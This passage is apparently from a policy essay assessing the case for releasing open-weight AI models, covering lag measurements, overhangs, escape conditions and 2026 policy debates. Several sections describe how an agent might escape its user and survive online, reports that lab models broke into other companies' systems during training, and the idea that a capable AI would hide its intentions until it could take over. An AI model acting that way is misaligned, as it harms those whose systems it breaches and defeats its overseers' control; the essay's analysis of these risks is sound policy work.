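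Greenblatt thought release could still be worthwhile because open models reduce a larger danger, an AI takeover, which Greenblatt considered roughly 30% likely. In Greenblatt's view, they do this by helping outside safety researchers and showing the public what AI can do. Greenblatt therefore advised people who worry mainly about loss of control not to campaign against release at this level of capability. Greenblatt would not campaign for it either, and called release "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. Greenblatt also expected open release to become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research or survive on their own.

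A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not Greenblatt's own, shows how little benefit would be enough. Suppose that extinction would kill all 8 billion people alive. The deaths of one year are offset if release cuts the chance of extinction by

100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000125,

or 0.00125 percentage points. That is one chance in 80,000.

This calculation leaves out several things. The deaths recur every year, so offsetting ten years of them would take a reduction ten times as large. Counting future generations would make the required reduction smaller. The calculation also counts a death from a pandemic that somebody helped to cause the same as a death that somebody failed to prevent, and many people would reject that. Finally, if the same release also speeds up dangerous AI, that harm has to be subtracted from the benefit.

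The disagreement is therefore about the size of the research benefit. Nobody can measure a change of one in 80,000 in the chance of extinction. People who think open weights help alignment even slightly will find the condition easy to meet, but those who see no net effect will find nothing to offset 100,000 deaths a year. One commenter told Greenblatt that safety researchers had barely used the weights of the Chinese company DeepSeek's largest models, R1 and V3, and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Casper and colleagues, by contrast, credit the release of R1 with making independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible.

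Studies of which models researchers use mostly support the commenter. If that pattern holds, developers could publish small models and withhold the largest while keeping much of the research benefit. Small models reach dangerous levels of biological ability later than large ones, and the commenter thought developers would give up less by leaving biology out of the small models' training data. Greenblatt acknowledged that better access to closed models would also reduce the benefit of open ones.

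### Overhangs

If thousands of people experiment with a model's weights, they will find its undiscovered abilities sooner, including any dangerous ones. Millidge replies that somebody will find them eventually, so the mistake is creating this overhang of undiscovered abilities. On this view, keeping the weights closed is like protecting a system by hiding how it works, a practice that security experts call "security through obscurity" and distrust.

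The reply works for a model well behind the frontier, because the labs have probably already found most of what it can do. It is weaker when a delay would give people time to prepare. An extra year might be enough to introduce DNA screening or repair vulnerable software. Security researchers who find a flaw usually give the vendor time to fix it before publishing it, so the comparison with computer security supports some delay. Seger and colleagues add that flaws in AI models are often harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software.

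Millidge's own warning about overhangs in open models near the frontier also depends on speed. Such models are a special concern only if it matters how quickly people exploit an overhang.

### One dominant AI or many

Some people hope that a single well-aligned AI, or the company that controls it, will gain enough power to keep everyone else's AI in check. Millidge agrees that open release makes this harder, but counts that as an advantage, because the plan requires great trust in one company's competence and values. Millidge also thinks no one will gain that much power unless AI improves itself extremely quickly, and expects slower progress.

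If progress is slow, the reply is a good one, because there would never have been a safe monopoly for open release to undermine. If progress is fast, a lead of a few months could be decisive, and open models that far behind would not stop the leader. To do so, they would have to stay very close to the frontier, where Millidge says open release becomes dangerous. Several competing labs under regulation could also provide some protection against a monopoly.

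Spreading a technology widely increases the chance that someone will cause a disaster with it. Suppose each organisation with a powerful model has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster that year is about 0.5% with five such organisations and over 99% with 5,000. Having many outside researchers work independently makes a breakthrough more likely, but it also makes it more likely that one of them will cause an accident. Millidge could fairly reply that no 2023 model let a single user do that much damage, but this would have to be checked again for every stronger model.

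### Faster capabilities research

In his fourth premise, Millidge grants that open weights speed up capabilities research, but argues that they speed up alignment research more. The difference between the two speedups matters more than the size of either. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away and the alignment work needed to make it safe would take twelve. If open release makes alignment research 20% faster, that work takes ten years. If it also makes capabilities research 5% faster, dangerous AI arrives after about nine and a half years, so it precedes the alignment work by six months instead of two years. But if capabilities research goes 25% faster, dangerous AI arrives after eight years. The gap is then two years again, and governments have less time to prepare.

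Nobody has measured either speed-up, but Millidge may have underestimated the one for capabilities. Supporters of open release often list faster AI progress among its benefits. In the papers Miller and colleagues reviewed, researchers used open weights to compress models, combine them and train them further, all of which can make AI cheaper or more capable. Millidge is right that large companies would carry on without this help, but they also gain from it because they can read the papers and adopt whatever works.

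Greenblatt mentions two further effects on the pace of AI development. Free models may slow it by reducing the leading companies' profits, and so the money they have to invest in stronger models, though Greenblatt considers this speculative. But a release can speed it up by revealing technical advances that competitors did not have, through the model's design or clues about its training. This matters little when open developers are catching up with methods the leading labs already know, as they were in 2023, but much more if an open developer discovers something first.

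## When open release should stop: the two conditions and the policy debate

Millidge expected open release to become harmful if open models overtook those of the big labs, or if open developers published agents that could escape their users and survive online. By early December 2026 open models had not taken the lead, and there was no good evidence that anyone had openly released such an agent. But the essay's argument also depends on open models trailing by "a significant margin", and that margin has shrunk a great deal since 2023.

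### How far behind are open models?

Researchers measure an open model's lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high on the same test. The lag is the time from that closed model's release to the release of the open model's weights. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1-preview on several tests, on 20 January 2025, so R1's lag on those tests was 130 days.

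The answer depends on the tests. Epoch AI, a research group, merges many benchmarks into one index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index from the company Artificial Analysis. Another 2026 comparison covered 17 benchmarks and separated public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't look up. Two government bodies ran their own tests: CAISI (2026), the American centre for AI testing, and Britain's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

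| Measurement | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general index, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, general index, May 2026 | The best since January | 4 months on average |
| 17 benchmarks, public tests | The best at the time | 4–6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, private tests | The best at the time | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, combined capabilities, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
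| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because people measure it at different times. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, when the model was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. If an open developer publishes a model every three months, and each is two months behind when it is released, the lag moves between two and five months and averages three and a half. Two accurate measurements could therefore differ by up to three months.

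The choice of tests probably matters more. In the 17-benchmark comparison, open models were nearly twice as far behind on private tests as on public ones. The researchers suspect that open developers let some public questions into their training data, or tune their models to do well on them. If so, the longer lag is more accurate, and the lag on real work may be longer still. But private tests may also overstate the lag. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals.

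It is also unclear whether the lag is growing. On those 17 benchmarks, it was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists estimates of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. But AISI found that the lag in hacking ability had narrowed. Open models from most of 2025 were six to ten months behind, while GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on long simulated attacks.

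A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party rejected the assumption that Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. It cites an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model released five months earlier. That gap is close to Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. The size of the gap had changed less than the amount of damage a model five or six months behind could do.

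Months are also a poor measure of the gap when progress is fast. On the index Raschka used, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323. Kimi was about three months behind the closed models and about three months ahead of Ergo, but the first gap was more than twice as large in points. In July, the blogger thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a smaller lag than before, "but the months are denser now".

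### Close to the frontier

An open developer has already beaten the leading labs at front-end coding, which means building the visible parts of websites and apps. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in this area when it launched in July 2026, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the model "significantly below" the frontier in hacking. A lead in one kind of programming falls well short of Millidge's first condition.

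The labs' real lead is probably longer than the table suggests because they don't release everything. Raschka points out that they may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. One lab, for example, considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Such models count towards the first condition, since an open developer who reaches a level that a lab has already explored in private is still catching up. They do less for public safety because only defenders with access to the closed model can make full use of the lag, which AISI treats as time to prepare.

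By Marks's rough estimate, Llama 2 was just over twenty months behind when the essay appeared. The same method, applied up to the date of writing, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro three months behind, and the highest estimate in the table is ten months. The gap has narrowed since 2023, though less in ability than in time, because progress is now faster.

Whether a few months are enough depends on the danger. Preparing for an engineered pandemic would take years. Software companies can repair many flaws in a few months, but attackers are getting faster too. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

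Millidge's warning about overhangs is the hardest part to check, because it depends on whether users can improve an open model faster than a lab improves a closed one. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it, because progress now depends so heavily on computing power. The open models in the table all came from companies, which fits this view, but the table would include a much-improved amateur version only if somebody had tested it.

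### Agents that escape

To survive independently, an agent would have to get away from the person running it, find computers to run on, pay for them or break into them, and stop people from shutting it down. An open-weight agent doesn't need to steal its own weights, because anyone can download them. But the strongest open models need a lot of expensive hardware, which makes a runaway copy harder to hide and maintain.

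Official tests have measured one useful ability, breaking into networks. A full attack on AISI's simulated company network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. The British and American agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it network access.

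These tests show that in mid-2026 open models still lacked some of the hacking skill that an escape would probably require. They don't settle whether any open model meets Millidge's second condition. The simulated network had no active defenders, and completing the whole attack would not show that a model could leave its user, copy itself elsewhere and stay online.

The best-known escapes of 2026 involved closed labs. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted their models had broken into other companies' systems during training. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during OpenAI's breach. Hugging Face's chief executive said that similar defences could stop millions of other attacks. A critic in the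 same article called that overstated because hospitals can't adapt within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

On this evidence, Millidge was right that the labs would have the more capable agents, but the suggestion that they might control them more firmly now looks optimistic. The incidents don't show that open models are safer, because the labs' agents were stronger and a large company is more likely than a hobbyist to notice and report a break-in. Breaking into another company's system is also much easier than surviving there once people have noticed.

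Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought in 2024 that rogue open models that escaped and spread across the internet would gain little power, and that AI systems inside influential institutions were a greater danger. If Ngo is right, an open model could meet the second condition without adding much to the risk of catastrophe. This argument is less reassuring now that models are good at hacking, since an escaped model might break into those institutions.

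### The July letter and Amodei's reply

Kimi K3 also started a political argument. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026, technology companies led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded with an open letter, which appears on Microsoft's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 organisations, including EleutherAI and Goodfire, had signed by 3 August. Google and OpenAI also signed, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

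The signatories accept that modified versions of a published model are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that many outsiders can find flaws and develop safeguards that a closed developer might miss. The second argument is close to Millidge's. But most of the letter is about cost, competition and customers' control over their own systems, and many of the signatories make money when people run open models. The letter contains nothing like Millidge's two conditions. Its signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which could mean acting only after a release has done damage.

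Three days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. Amodei thinks banning American businesses from using them would do little for safety, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He is more afraid that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and publishing the weights would not change that danger. He wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against companies that copy American models on an industrial scale by training on their outputs.

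Amodei also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years. Anthropic has a commercial interest here too, since it sells access to closed models.

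Testing models before release fits Millidge's argument better than the letter does, because someone has to find out whether a model meets either of the two conditions, and after release is too late. If weaker models were exempt, as Amodei proposes, most outside interpretability research could continue.

Amodei doesn't say what should happen after a bad test result. Since only a closed developer can monitor users, the same result might delay a closed model and rule out an open one. Alexander noticed that Amodei praised only open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Mandatory testing could therefore turn into a ban on the strongest open models. Millidge would presumably accept such a ban for agents that can escape, but he would have less reason to accept it for hacking, which he treated as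 ordinary misuse.

### Quiet neutrality

In 2023 Millidge described an alignment community that often pressed labs to keep their weights closed and lobbied governments to suppress open development. In August 2026, however, Alexander wrote that most AI safety organisations had "remained quietly neutral" and that he knew of none that had campaigned mainly against open weights. He said a few had proposed policies that would rule out open weights, but they treated this as an unwanted side effect. Both descriptions are personal impressions, and Alexander says he may have missed some groups, so they are weak evidence of how much opinion has changed.

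Alexander is neutral because he thinks safety advocates would waste their influence by fighting open release now, not because he agrees with Millidge. He expects open release to prove unsustainable. He argues that governments rarely prepare for disasters but react strongly after the first one. AI would probably make terrorists twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so an early attack that killed a few people would bring restrictions in time. He makes an exception for an AI takeover, because a clever enough AI would hide its intentions until it could win.

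This plan has a serious weakness because a ban after the first attack would stop new releases but leave the model used in the attack on thousands of computers. Governments may also react less strongly than Alexander expects. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Two weeks later, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no blanket American ban. A bank breach in another country may have been too small or too far away to count as the warning Alexander has in mind.

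### A delay before release

In *Thoughts on open source AI*, Marks had suggested a way to act earlier. The plan adapts the delay security researchers allow before publishing a flaw. Google, for instance, allowed 90 days after breaking SHA-1, a widely used method for checking that data has not changed. Somebody would test what harm a new model could do if anyone could download and modify it, and the developer could publish the weights once governments and companies had defences ready.

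Marks set no deadline, so if a defence took ten years, the developer would have to wait that long. One commenter replied that this would in practice ban most open models, since nobody would have much reason to finish the defences or certify that they were good enough. In July 2024 Ngo took up the idea, crediting Marks, but preferred a fixed waiting period that red tape and special interests couldn't prolong. Ngo would introduce it only if open models looked likely to catch up with closed ones. Ngo thought that open models were a year or two behind at the time, and that ideally they would stay that far behind.

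Moonshot has already done something similar on a very small scale. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes used the interval to make their preliminary assessment. If nothing else had changed, a 90-day wait would have put Kimi K3.1 Pro 154 days behind at release instead of 64.

Of these proposals, the fixed delay fits Millidge's argument best. It would guarantee some of the margin that the essay took for granted. Researchers would still get the weights, though later, and many of them study models that are years old anyway. The delay would help only if people used it to prepare, and 90 days is far too short to prepare for a new virus. Marks also warned that, under either version, a model might be harmless when its developer publishes it and become dangerous months later, when people can combine it with a stronger closed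 model.

### What governments have done

The United States had not banned open-weight models or required safety testing for them. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. Xinhua reported that the testing framework the White House showed companies in August was voluntary and excluded American open-weight models, although officials might review one that made a breakthrough. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described reported plans to include powerful open models. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders couldn't check which models it covered.

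An exemption for open models protects research but fits badly with Millidge's two conditions, because officials would check the models that nobody can withdraw the least. The best defence of the exemption is that closed models are ahead, so testing them today gives some warning of what open models will be able to do in a few months. But those tests can't show how an open model behaves after someone removes its safeguards.

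Congress has been more interested in competition with China. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The House committees' November report likewise recommends building an American alternative and tracking where Chinese models are used. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

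American rules can have only a limited effect because the strongest open models are Chinese. A waiting period that applied only to American developers would delay Ergo, which is already six months behind, but not Kimi. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to some testing because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

China may also restrict open release for its own reasons. The House committees say that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If China stopped releasing its best weights, researchers elsewhere would have to fall back on models like Ergo, regardless of US policy.
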